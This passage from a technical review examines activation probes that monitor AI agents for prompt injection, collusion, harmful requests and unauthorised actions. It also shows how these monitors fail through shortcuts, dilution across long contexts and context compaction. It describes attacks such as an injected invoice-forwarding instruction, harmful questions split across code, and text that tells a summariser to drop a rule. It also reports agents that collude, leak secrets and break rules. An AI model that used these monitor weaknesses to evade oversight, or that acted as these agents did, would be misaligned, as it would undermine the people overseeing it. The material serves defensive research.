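Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested this by rebuilding the probe of Dong and colleagues on six models and comparing it with a logistic regression on seven numbers that describe only the conversation. Four of the numbers describe position, such as the step number and the number of messages so far, and three are text lengths. When the test tasks came from the same applications as the training tasks, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, almost as high as the probes' 0.97 to 1.00. In new applications it still reached 0.91 to 0.96. The position numbers alone reached 0.80 to 0.86.

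The baseline does so well because the negatives are other moments in attacked runs, which differ from the positives in timing and in how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath therefore built harmless cases to pair with attacks at the same point in the same task. In most pairs, the harmless case was identical to the attack except for the injected text.

The table shows the median share of each type of case that the probes flagged across the six models in familiar applications, using the default threshold of 0.5. The right-hand column shows results for a probe whose negative training examples included twins and look-alikes.

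| Test case | Should it raise an alarm? | Standard probe | With matched negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that fooled the agent | Yes | 100% | 99% |
| The attacker's request as plain text | Yes | 98% | 96% |
| Clean twin, without the injection | No | 80% | 17% |
| Look-alike, a harmless notice in the attack's formatting | No | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a person, such as to bring a laptop | No | 90% | 33% |

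The standard probe's median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87 against clean twins, so it was responding partly to the injection and partly to the point in the conversation. The drop was largest for Qwen3.5-9B, where a threshold that flagged 5% of clean twins caught only 7% of attacks.

With the matched negatives and a new classifier, the AUROC against twins rose to 0.98. Some of the gain came from the classifier, which reached 0.92 on the old data. The reduction in false alarms came mostly from the new data. Adding only twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the runs cut them only to 45%. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the probe still flagged many twins. The improvement carried over only partly to other formats. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices in two attack formats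 that the training look-alikes had not used, the improved probe still flagged 49% of the notices.

A stricter threshold hides much of the problem. The next table shows the share of successful attacks each probe caught when the threshold flagged 1% of normal tool outputs, either in the training applications or in the one under test.

| Where the 1% threshold was set | Familiar applications: standard probe | Familiar: matched negatives | New applications: standard probe | New: matched negatives |
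|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training applications | 79% | 95% | 80% | 82% |
| Application under test | 86% | 94% | 87% | 74% |

With a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, the standard probe caught more attacks than the improved one. The shortcut mainly caused false alarms at the default threshold, where the standard probe sent 315,000 of every million tool outputs for a second check, compared with 74,000 for the improved probe. The simulated traffic contained few harmless instructions, which are common in real email.

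None of these results measure memory, because in every attack case the injection was in the tool output the agent had just read. Even an AUROC of 0.98 against clean twins is therefore no evidence that a probe could detect the invoice instruction 37,000 tokens later.

### Controls for banners and for attacks that work

Earlier the same year, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, had found similar shortcuts in an agent that uses websites through screenshots. Their probe combined activations from several groups of tokens, so it was not a final-token probe, but the controls apply to either kind. It distinguished screenshots with a malicious banner from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. Li and colleagues then kept the banner's position, font and colour and changed only its content:

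| Malicious banner compared with | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scrambled text | 0.489 |
| A harmless command | 0.718 |
| A coloured rectangle without text | 0.990 |

The probe mostly detected that a banner contained text. It may also have been modestly sensitive to the text's meaning, because the 95% interval for scrambled text is wide (0.33 to 0.65, with only 20 test runs) and the probe scored 0.718 against harmless commands.

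For injections in a page's text, four simple numbers gave an AUROC of 1.000, while the probes reached 0.705 and 0.771. The perfect score was guaranteed because one of the numbers was the difference in length from the clean version, which is zero for every clean case. A real monitor would not have that number. Li and colleagues also ran a more informative comparison, between malicious insertions and harmless ones of roughly equal length. The probes tended to score the harmless ones higher (AUROCs of 0.355 and 0.362).

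Probes at the last token can measure different things even when the harmless prompts share the attacks' template. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five internal signals on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same template. Two came from linear probes on the prompt's final activation. PIShield was trained to separate injected prompts from clean ones, and the other probe was adapted from Dong and colleagues' exposure probe. A third signal, Attention Tracker, measures how far certain heads at the last position shift their attention away from the user's instruction.

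| AUROC against harmless prompts | Qwen3.6-35B, successful attacks | Qwen3.6-35B, failed attacks | Gemma-4-26B, successful attacks | Gemma-4-26B, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

PIShield did worst on the attacks that succeeded, which matter most. It may partly detect whether the model has recognised an attack, and that recognition would also make the attack more likely to fail. But Gupta and Tembey had replaced some failed attacks with rewritten versions that succeeded, 53 for Qwen and 234 for Gemma, so successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording. A probe for exposure should detect both successful and failed attacks, since predicting whether the agent will comply is a separate task. An overall AUROC can hide poor detection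 of either kind of attack.

### Collusion probes that read the instruction

The same error occurs with other targets. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) studied probes meant to detect AI agents that secretly work together. In their main task, a committee of agents discusses a case for four rounds and then votes. Some members receive a private brief telling them to steer the group towards the option the evidence doesn't support. The probes read the activation at the last token of each public message. Published probes of this type had near-perfect AUROCs, but in those tests every colluder had received such a brief and no honest agent had.

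Mohsin and Rahman added agents who received the same brief and a note saying they had decided not to go along, and who then refused in private. A probe trained by the published method could not tell colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46). When the researchers included refusers as negatives in the training data, the AUROC rose to 1.00. But it fell to 0.61 when they removed the brief and the private messages from the context and rescored the same public messages. In tests with two other models and a code-review task, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80.

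Removing the brief also gives the probe unfamiliar input, which could lower its score for unrelated reasons. To test whether any trace of the decision itself remained, Mohsin and Rahman trained another probe on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen freely whether to collude. After the brief was removed, this probe still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, so the decision did leave some trace. However, at a 1% false-positive rate, even the best version of this probe caught only 45% of collusion attempts.

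Detecting the brief is a mistake for a probe meant to monitor decisions, but it is encouraging for the detection of earlier content. The brief was in the system prompt, before the discussion, and the probe could still detect it after four rounds. However, the brief remained relevant to everything the agents wrote, and groups of two or more also discussed the plan in private before each round. An injected instruction that an agent read once and ignored would have no such reminders.

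### Controls to run, in order

These studies suggest five controls for a final-token probe meant to detect injected instructions. Their order matters because passing a later control means little if the data fail an earlier one.

1. Match length, turn number and formatting. In the running example, the clean twin would be the matched harmless transcript used for tracing, and the look-alike would have a harmless notice in the invoice instruction's formatting. If a classifier that sees only lengths and turn numbers can still predict the label, the data are not matched. If they are matched and the probe flags clean twins, it is reacting to the point in the conversation or to the surrounding text. If it flags look-alikes, it is reacting to the formatting.

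2. Put harmless instructions in the same place, such as a request that staff bring their laptops to a workshop. A probe that flags these detects commands in general rather than commands that conflict with the user's request. It may still be useful as a first filter where such text is rare, but in an email assistant it would raise constant false alarms.

3. If the claim is about memory, count later turns as positives and report them separately from the turn right after the injection. As in the distance sweep, the later text should be the same with and without the injection. Kale and Vishwanath used a suitable method to check their twins, in which they replayed the tool calls of a clean run with the injection inserted. Without this step, a late probe might detect that the agent has already sent the invoices. If the probe works only right after the injection, it is a detector for the latest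 tool output. If a new probe trained on later turns fails as well, the trace has probably faded, and the sweep can show where.

4. Hold out whole tasks, including the application, the user's request, the attacker's goal and the wording of the attack. Names and account numbers should change too, because AgentDojo reuses the same attacker account within an application, and a probe could learn to recognise it. A lower AUROC on new tasks means that the probe learned details of the old ones. If the AUROC holds but the false-positive rate changes, the ranking carries over and the threshold does not. The improved probe of Kale and Vishwanath flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks in new applications at the default threshold, compared with 96% in familiar ones.

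5. Compare the probe with a simple text classifier trained on the same examples. Kale and Vishwanath used one that counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output. In familiar applications, it separated attacks from clean twins with an AUROC of 0.99, against 0.98 for their probe. A tie like this does not prove that the probe reads only vocabulary, but it means that the test gives no reason to prefer activations. The probe did have an advantage in new applications. With a threshold set on the training applications, it caught 82% of successful attacks, while the text classifier caught 38%.

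For a long transcript, the text classifier should score each tool output as it arrives. It can then read the invoice instruction directly at token 3,000, however much text follows.

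## Reading every token and combining the scores

A probe can also score the activation at every token, including those in the invoice instruction, instead of only the last. A fixed rule then combines the 40,000 scores into one, a step called pooling. Later text doesn't change the activations at the instruction's tokens, so the monitor no longer depends on the model to carry information forward. It depends instead on the pooling rule to make the instruction's 40 scores stand out among the 40,000.

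### Five pooling rules

Let s_t = w·h_t + b be the probe's score at token t, and n the number of tokens. The simplest rule is the mean:

score = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

For a linear probe, averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, so training needs only one vector per text.

An exponential moving average (EMA) follows the recent scores. At each token it moves part of the way from its old value to the new score, and the final score is the highest value it reaches:

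E_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·E_(t−1), starting from E_0 = 0

score = the largest E_t

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed this rule for monitoring Anthropic's models in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), with α set to 0.5. They trained the probe on average activations and used the moving average only at test time.

An attention probe learns how much each token should count. It has one weight vector, q, for a token's importance and another, v, for its score:

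score = Σ e^(q·h_t)·(v·h_t) / Σ e^(q·h_t)

This is the same softmax weighting that a model's attention heads use, but with one fixed query. A probe can have several such heads of its own and add up their results. A per-head maximum drops the weighting and takes the highest value that each head k finds anywhere in the text:

score = Σ_k max_t (v_k·h_t)

The last rule, the maximum of rolling means, averages the scores in every stretch of w consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

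score = max_t (s_(t−w+1) + … + s_t) / w

McKenzie and colleagues used windows of 40 tokens. Kramár and colleagues used windows of 10 and weighted the tokens within each window by attention.

Suppose the 40 tokens of the invoice instruction each score +6, every other token scores −1, and the monitor raises an alarm above 0. The last column of the table is for a harmless transcript in which one stray token scores +6. For the attention probe, assume q·h_t is 5 higher at tokens that score +6 than at the rest.

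| Pooling rule | With the instruction | Without it | One stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.993 | −1 | −0.9998 |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | 6 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Attention, one head | −0.09 | −1 | −0.97 |
| Maximum, one head | 6 | −1 | 6 |
| Maximum of 10-token means | 6 | −1 | −0.3 |

The instruction moves the mean by only 0.007. A lower threshold would help only if the means of harmless transcripts varied by less than that, which is unlikely. The maximum is too sensitive, because it gives a single odd token the same score as a 40-token instruction, which is why a simple maximum flagged every harmless prompt in Doda's test. An EMA with α at 0.5 is almost as sensitive to single tokens, since the latest three tokens have 87.5% of the weight.

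The 10-token window detects the instruction and is not triggered by the stray token. Its width is a guess about how long the evidence will be. A 40-token window would also score 6 here, but wider windows score lower, reaching 0 at 280 tokens.

The attention probe narrowly misses the instruction, though whether it misses depends on the length of the text. Its score rises above 0 only if the instruction gets more than a seventh of the weight. For that, q·h_t must be higher on the instruction than on the rest of the text by 1.4 in a text of 1,000 tokens, 5.1 in one of 40,000 and 8.3 in one of a million. Training only on short texts does little to push this advantage much above what those texts require.

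### Google DeepMind's test at a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues tested whether probes trained on short inputs still work on inputs near Gemini's length limit. The probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and were trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data was 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starts and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also set the alarm threshold on short inputs, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

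The long harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, with a maximum of 1,040,000. Each combined an ordinary coding request with the contents of related public code repositories. The long attacks were built similarly, with the harmful request placed before all the code, after all of it, or just before the last repository.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long inputs |
|---|---|---|
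| Mean, linear | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| EMA, linear | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Per-head maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Per-head maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Maximum of rolling means, with attention (the selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs as well | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the text | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The mean probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and the attention probe 9.98%, so both could recognise most harmful requests until a lot of code surrounded them. On long inputs, the attention probe raised no false alarms and missed seven attacks in eight, as one would expect if most of its weight had gone to the code. Kramár and colleagues write that it raises too many alarms on long inputs, which is the opposite of what they measured.

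The 20-head maximum also raises false alarms because longer texts give it more chances to find a harmless token that scores above the threshold. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, independently of the others. A harmless text of 1,000 tokens then raises an alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. A threshold chosen on short texts is therefore far too low for long ones. Averaging over 10 tokens before taking the maximum makes false alarms much rarer, because several neighbouring tokens have to score high together.

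None of the cyberattack tests included a final-token probe, so these results are not direct evidence about one. The miss rates of 99.13% and 87.88% come from averaging over a very long text, which a final-token probe doesn't do. Kramár and colleagues also don't give separate results for the three places where they inserted the request. A final-token probe would presumably have detected requests most easily when they came after the code, but this is a guess.

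The ranking among the better designs is uncertain. Most of the miss rates fit whole numbers of attacks out of 231, although the paper lists 1,718 long attacks in its test data. If the total was 231, the selected probe missed seven attacks and the EMA probe missed four. The difference in false alarms is much more certain. Of 812 harmless inputs, the selected probe flagged 10 and the EMA probe flagged 110.

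Training on long inputs also fixed the attention probe, but it increased the cost of training 22-fold. At 8 kilobytes per token, one layer's activations for a million-token input take up about 8 gigabytes, so the training set does not fit in the accelerators' memory and has to move in and out. The selected probe was nearly as accurate after training only on short inputs.

An automated search produced similar designs. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 variants. Early in the run, it found a version of the per-head maximum. Its final design uses both the highest and the lowest value of each learned feature. That design missed 4.76% of the long attacks, with a false alarm rate of 1.72%. The search got some feedback from long inputs, which gave this design a small advantage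 over the others.

Pooling solves dilution, but the probe can still fail to recognise an attack. The selected probe missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42.46% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues got a lower overall error by sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of inputs on which the probe was least certain, though the margins of error were wide.

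### Direct comparisons with the last token

McKenzie and colleagues compared six kinds of probe, and the last-token probe did consistently badly. They trained all of them on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, using about 8,000 short messages that GPT-4o wrote for the purpose. They tested them on conversations from other sources, including medical records, tool use and requests in several languages. Attention, softmax and mean probes did best. A softmax probe weights each token by that token's score, so it falls between a mean and a maximum. The other two probes, which used maximum rules, nearly matched these three on one set of medical dialogues, where the level of stakes may have depended on a few specific words.

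In a post about this work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues suggest that the last-token and maximum probes did worse because they focus on a few intense activations and miss the broader context. This explanation fits the maximum probes but not the last-token probe, because the last token is chosen for its position, not its intensity, and can attend to the whole conversation. The change of data may also be a reason. The training messages were about 20 to 200 words long, while the test conversations ran to as many as 4,000 tokens and ended in different ways. A probe that reads one token is more vulnerable to such a change than one that averages over hundreds.

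The best evidence comes from Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*. They studied seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The probes read the prompt and the chain of thought and predicted whether the answer would be harmful. The researchers trained the probes on four kinds of text, and the table gives the AUROC for each, averaged over the seven models.

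| Training text | Last token | Mean pooling | Maximum pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled conversations inside a template | 0.705 | 0.931 | 0.921 |
| Labelled responses alone inside a template | 0.533 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| Labelled conversations in chat format | 0.787 | 0.924 | 0.940 |
| The models' own prompts and reasoning | 0.855 | 0.954 | 0.960 |

The last-token probe did worse than both pooled probes in all 28 combinations of model and training text. It averaged 0.720, compared with 0.913 for mean pooling and 0.925 for maximum pooling. It was close to chance only when the training text contained responses without the prompts, where its scores ranged from 0.353 to 0.713 across models.

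Much of that gap seems to come from the readout token rather than from missing information. The template ended with "The above content is", whereas a chain of thought can end in many ways, so the last-token probe was probably tested on readout tokens unlike any in its training. When the training text was the models' own reasoning, the gap between the last-token probe and maximum pooling shrank from 0.345 to 0.105. That gap is still large, and the target was an upcoming action, which should suit a last-token probe.

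The last-token score was also unstable. On a scale from 0 to 1, it changed by 0.26 on average from one token of the reasoning to the next, so reading it one token later could change the monitor's result. The pooled scores changed much more smoothly.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues used small neural networks rather than linear probes, applying them to 12 to 14 layers at once, with 46 to 86 million parameters in total. For maximum pooling, they kept the highest value so far of each of 256 learned features and then classified the result. Because they trained the features with the maximum in place, the features had to stay low throughout harmless text. That may be why maximum pooling did not produce the false alarms that result from applying a last-token probe to every token and taking the highest score.

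Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained a second classifier on features describing the whole course of the pooled score, such as its trend, its peaks and where it settled. In the 34 comparisons where the pooled score alone had an AUROC below 0.70, the second classifier raised AUROC by 0.217 on average. Some of the largest gains overstate how much it helped. With Gemma-4-12B, the pooled score had an AUROC of 0.307 on one unfamiliar dataset, and a second classifier trained on that dataset reached 0.933. But the pooled score had ranked the cases backwards, so reversing it would have given 0.693.

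### Where the last token does as well

In some tests, probing only the last token has matched or beaten pooling across tokens. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared probes on two small Gemma models. Mean pooling generally won on 11 datasets that included news topics, product reviews and jailbreak prompts. The last token generally won on a second collection, Neurons in a Haystack. The name refers to a search for neurons, not for text hidden in long documents. Attention probes had no clear advantage over the last token on that collection.

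In principle, an attention probe should never do much worse than a last-token probe. EleutherAI's version can learn to give later positions more weight, and if this weighting is strong enough, the probe uses only the last token. When the probe does worse in practice, the likely cause is limited training data or imperfect training, not the pooling rule.

Probing the last token can also be competitive when a question is added after the content. For their "suffix probe", Cunningham, Peng and colleagues appended a request to check whether the conversation contained information useful for biological weapons, with a warning that it might be hidden or in code words, and then read the last token. They trained the probe on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and tested it on about 6,500 harmful ones, including attacks that had worked on other Claude models.

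The suffix probe did about as well as the EMA probe. Their performance fell between that of two separate classifiers, which used 2% and 9% of the main model's compute. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier tested, which used 0.6%. The comparison covered only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, so it reflects the conditions in which a monitor would work. By the researchers' rough estimates, the suffix probe added 3% to the main model's compute and the EMA probe added 0.1%. The suffix probe added more because it required processing the question, which was about 90 words long.

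In these exceptions, as in the successes in detecting injected instructions, either the property was easy to read at the end of the text or something just before the readout token made it relevant. None of the comparisons placed a short piece of evidence tens of thousands of tokens before the end and tested a last-token probe against a window.

### Training a probe to expect one harmful passage

Anthropic's next system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), changed how the probe learns. The probe was meant to follow an exchange token by token and stop a reply partway if needed, but the training labels applied to whole exchanges. If a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same harmless paragraph, ordinary training pushes the probe's estimated probability of harm for that paragraph towards 0.5.

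They made two changes. First, they averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not dominate. Second, they weighted the training loss towards the positions where this average, m_t, was highest:

weight at t = e^(m_t/τ) / Σ_u e^(m_u/τ)

They set τ to 1. In the running example, the 40 instruction tokens would get about 41% of the weight, although they make up only 0.1% of the text. The probe can therefore give low scores to most of a harmful transcript without much penalty. In a harmless transcript, the same rule puts the weight on the highest scores, the ones that would cause a false alarm. The effect depends on length, and the same 40 tokens would get about 91% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens.

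Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Each of the two changes reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most. About 1.4% of attacks got past the full probe, which read all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, and probes on fewer layers did worse. The full probe almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a separate language model. They cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so this result does not extend to the lengths in the DeepMind test. They also didn't compare the probe with a last-token reading.

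In the production version, the probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The final score for those is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. This works partly because the two make different mistakes. Over a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in a trial that did not affect users, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on all traffic. Testers found one serious weakness in roughly 1,700 hours of trying to break it.

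The same work describes an attack that defeats any search for a single harmful passage. An attacker splits a harmful question into fragments, hides each in a separate function in a large body of code, and asks the model to put them together and answer. No window of 10 or 16 tokens in the prompt contains the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that such attacks often became detectable once the model started its reply, because it reassembled the fragments there. Here a late reading may have an advantage over pooling the prompt, since only a later position can bring the fragments together. Pooling over the reply as well as the prompt covers both this case and a single harmful passage in the prompt.

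### Scoring each token once

With pooling, the monitor can score each token as the model processes it, update a few numbers and discard the activation, so it doesn't need to store the transcript's 330 megabytes of activations or go back over them.

| Pooling rule | What the monitor keeps |
|---|---|
| Mean | The sum of the scores and the number of tokens |
| EMA | The current average and the highest so far |
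| Per-head maximum | The highest value so far for each head |
| Maximum of rolling means | The latest w scores and the highest average so far |
| Attention | Two numbers for each head |

The attention probe is the least obvious case, because every new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues show that the probe still needs only its current score A and the total Z of the terms e^(q·h_t) so far. When a new token arrives with importance a = q·h and value c = v·h, the update is:

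new Z = Z + e^a

β = e^a / new Z

new A = A + β·(c − A)

Here β is the new token's share of the total weight. The earlier tokens' shares all shrink by the same factor, 1 − β, so the monitor can store their weighted average instead of each token's score. In practice the monitor stores the logarithm of Z, because Z can become too large for the computer's number format.

In the running example, ordinary tokens have an importance of 0 and a value of −1, and instruction tokens have an importance of 5 and a value of 6, as in the first table. After 3,000 ordinary tokens, Z is 3,000 and A is −1. The 40 instruction tokens add about 5,937 to Z and raise A to 3.65, well above the alarm threshold. The remaining 36,960 tokens add 36,960 to Z and lower A to −0.09.

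The same probe would therefore raise an alarm just after the instruction but not at the end of the transcript. Storing the highest value of A so far would preserve the alarm and requires one more number. This would not help if the instruction came near the end of a very long text, because Z would already be large when the instruction arrived. A window avoids this problem by excluding the tokens before it.

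Caching creates a problem when the probe scores each token only once. If the server reuses stored keys and values from an earlier turn, the model does not recompute the activations for that part of the conversation, so the probe cannot score them again. The developer has to save the pooling numbers with the cache, or the monitor will start each turn with no record of the earlier ones.

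## Placing readings along a transcript and setting the alarm

A developer whose probe scores every token must still decide which scores to act on and when. The developer may want to detect what somebody said earlier, what the model has just read, or what the model is about to do, and the best place to take a score is different for each.

### A place for each question

A monitor meant to detect what somebody said should score the content as it arrives. The invoice instruction is easiest to detect at its own tokens, around token 3,000. The main exception is harmful content split into fragments that look harmless separately, because only a later position can combine them.

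One reading at the end of each tool result or user message is usually enough to detect properties of what the model has just read. By then the model has processed the whole document, and the probe can read the same template token every time. Dong and colleagues' injection probes did best near this point and much worse after the agent's tool call.

The best place to read a probe for the model's next action is immediately before that action, after any written reasoning. Earlier readings do much worse, partly because the action may not be determined yet.

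The monitor can log its early findings outside the model. If it records "alarm in turn 2", it can look up that entry at token 40,000, even if the last activation holds no trace of the instruction that raised the alarm. The log takes a few bytes per turn. However, an early score cannot account for later content, such as a request that makes an innocent-looking file dangerous.

### When old context disappears

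In long tasks, the last token may be unable to attend to earlier text because that text has been removed from the context. An agent's scaffold, the software that runs the model in a loop and manages its context, usually shortens the history when it has filled 90% to 95% of the context window. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, compaction, in which the scaffold has the model summarise its work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary. Another method replaces old tool outputs with a short placeholder and keeps the rest.

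Either method removes the 40 tokens of the invoice instruction, along with their keys and values. Replacing the web page with a placeholder also changes the text before every later token, so the model has to recompute those tokens' activations, which removes any copies of the instruction they held. A final-token probe could then detect the instruction only through the summary or something the agent wrote about it.

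Summaries often drop instructions. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, and checked which rules each summary still contained. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing from the first summary, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth, even though the scaffold included an instruction to keep constraints. In 44 real coding sessions, 81% of 269 user constraints survived the next summary. The summaries lost 6% of requirements for what to build and 37% of instructions about what not to do or touch.

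Other tests found much heavier losses. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test suite in which only 17% of user constraints survived compaction. According to Salle and colleagues, that work used mostly open-weight models and simulated compaction by cutting transcripts at 100,000 tokens. A developer would have to measure the loss for each model and scaffold.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often models break a rule after their context is compacted. Seven models each received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and later a request that broke it. None complied with the request while the rule was in context, but after one compaction they complied 30% of the time. In a check on five of the models, they broke the rule in 38% of cases where the summary had dropped it and in none where it had survived. Putting the rule back after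 every compaction took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero.

The same loss affects a probe meant to detect rule-breaking. If the rule is gone, the activation before the action may look like that of an agent doing permitted work.

A summary can also keep the injected instruction and lose its source. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes this failure in systems that condense an agent's memories. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the condensed memory kept a claim but dropped the limits on how the agent could use it. Labelling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. In the running example, a summary might include "forward the invoices to this address" but omit that the instruction came from the web page. A later injection probe would then run on text that looks like part of the user's task.

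The monitor should therefore score content before the scaffold removes it, and keep the alarm and its source outside the context. It should also score the summary as new content, because attackers can target the summary itself. Chen placed text in tool outputs that instructed the summarising model to leave out a rule. An optimised version of the text raised violations from 0% to 65% in a model that had resisted a fixed version.

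### How early a probe can forecast an action

Raghav tested how well a probe could forecast a leak at several distances from it. For up to 20 rounds, one agent pressured another to reveal a secret, and the probe read the last input token before each of the pressured agent's model calls. Each AUROC below compares calls only with others from the same scenario and round, so a probe that only tracked the round number would score 0.5. The results are for scenarios not used to train the probe.

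| Question for the probe | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Will this call leak the secret? | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Will the next call leak it? | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Will the agent leak it in this round or the next? | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Will the agent ever leak it? | 0.53 | 0.61 |

On a new set of episodes, the probe for the current call had an AUROC of 0.98 on Qwen3-32B and 0.82 on gpt-oss-20b. gpt-oss-20b writes private reasoning before it acts, and a probe that took the highest score over that reasoning reached 0.91. This is only weak evidence for reading later, because the test set contained 26 leaking calls, too few to rule out chance, and the two probes had been nearly equal on the earlier data (0.91 and 0.93).

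The Qwen3-32B probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%) at a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls. About a quarter of the calls it flagged were real leaks.

Most of this success did not require activations, because much of the evidence was in what the other agent had just said. A classifier trained on the same calls, using word counts from the latest message, had an AUROC of 0.96 on the new Qwen3-32B episodes, compared with 0.98 for the probe.

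The same pattern appears with other kinds of unauthorised action. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) built pairs of tasks that differed in one fact, such as a line in a policy. That fact decided whether the agent was allowed to act. Right after the agent read it, a linear probe forecast a later violation with an AUROC of 0.580. The AUROC rose to 0.941 after the agent's reasoning, just before the tool call. Text monitors did slightly worse than the probe at the first point and about as well or better at the second.

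Fayyazi and colleagues also used the forecast to intervene. A single intervention often only delayed the violation, because the context still supported it at the next turn. When they checked every action and sent repeated alarms to an approver, Gemma-4's violation rate fell from 70% to 9%, and the agent still completed all its authorised work. A monitor that can block actions should therefore take a reading before every action, including those after an alarm.

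### When the agent decides

A weak early forecast could mean that the probe misses a decision the agent has already made, or that the agent has not decided yet. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*. They replayed AgentDojo episodes up to the step where the agent first read an injection, then let the agent continue from there four or eight times and recorded whether it obeyed the injection.

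If the outcome is fixed when the agent reads the injection, repeated runs from one situation should all end the same way. If the agent decides later, they should differ. The researchers measured this with the read-time share:

V = variance of p(s) across situations / [y(1 − y)]

Here p(s) is the chance that the agent obeys from situation s, and y is the overall rate at which it obeys. V is 1 if the agent always obeys in some situations and never in the others, and 0 if it is equally likely to obey in all of them. If it obeyed 90% of the time in half the situations and 10% in the other half, V would be 0.64, and even a perfect monitor at reading time would have an AUROC of only 0.90.

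For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 across four applications without written reasoning and fell to 0.62 with it. Changing only the sampling settings barely changed V, so the reasoning seems to have caused the drop.

Jia and colleagues then cut the reasoning at several points and let the agent continue from each. In the banking tasks, the following shares of all the variation in outcomes were settled by then:

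| Point in the reasoning | Share of the outcome settled |
|---|---|
| Before it starts | 66% |
| 30% of the way through | 78% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 70% | 87% |

A developer cannot assume that the timing is the same in other models. Without reasoning, V was 0.53 for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B and 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reasoning made Qwen3-8B obey injections less often and the other two models obey them more often.

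Some of the poor forecasts were due to the probes themselves. At reading time, probes and simple text classifiers had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.80 on new user tasks, while the agents' own variability limited AUROC to between 0.83 and 0.99. In the first fifth of the reasoning, probes did no better than word-based classifiers. These probes averaged activations over the text so far, so a last-token probe might do somewhat better or worse.

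There was also no useful gap between the injection and the end of the context, because the newest tool output normally comes almost last. In 29% of the banking episodes in which the agent obeyed, it acted in the same step in which it read the injection. When Jia and colleagues moved the tool descriptions after the newest output, a probe could detect the coming action much earlier in the context. That apparent warning time came from the layout, which also made the agent less likely to obey.

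The case for detecting the injection when it arrives is just as strong, because whether the web page contains the invoice instruction is already determined at token 3,040, even if the agent takes another thousand tokens to decide what to do about it.

### A high AUROC with no alarms

A probe can rank cases well and still fail as an alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, monitored Qwen2.5-7B just after it read an injected tool output in AgentDojo and predicted whether it would carry out the injected task. The agent tried each case ten times. A probe on the average activation had an AUROC of 0.922 across attempts. At a threshold meant to raise false alarms in at most 5% of cases, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the injected task at least once.

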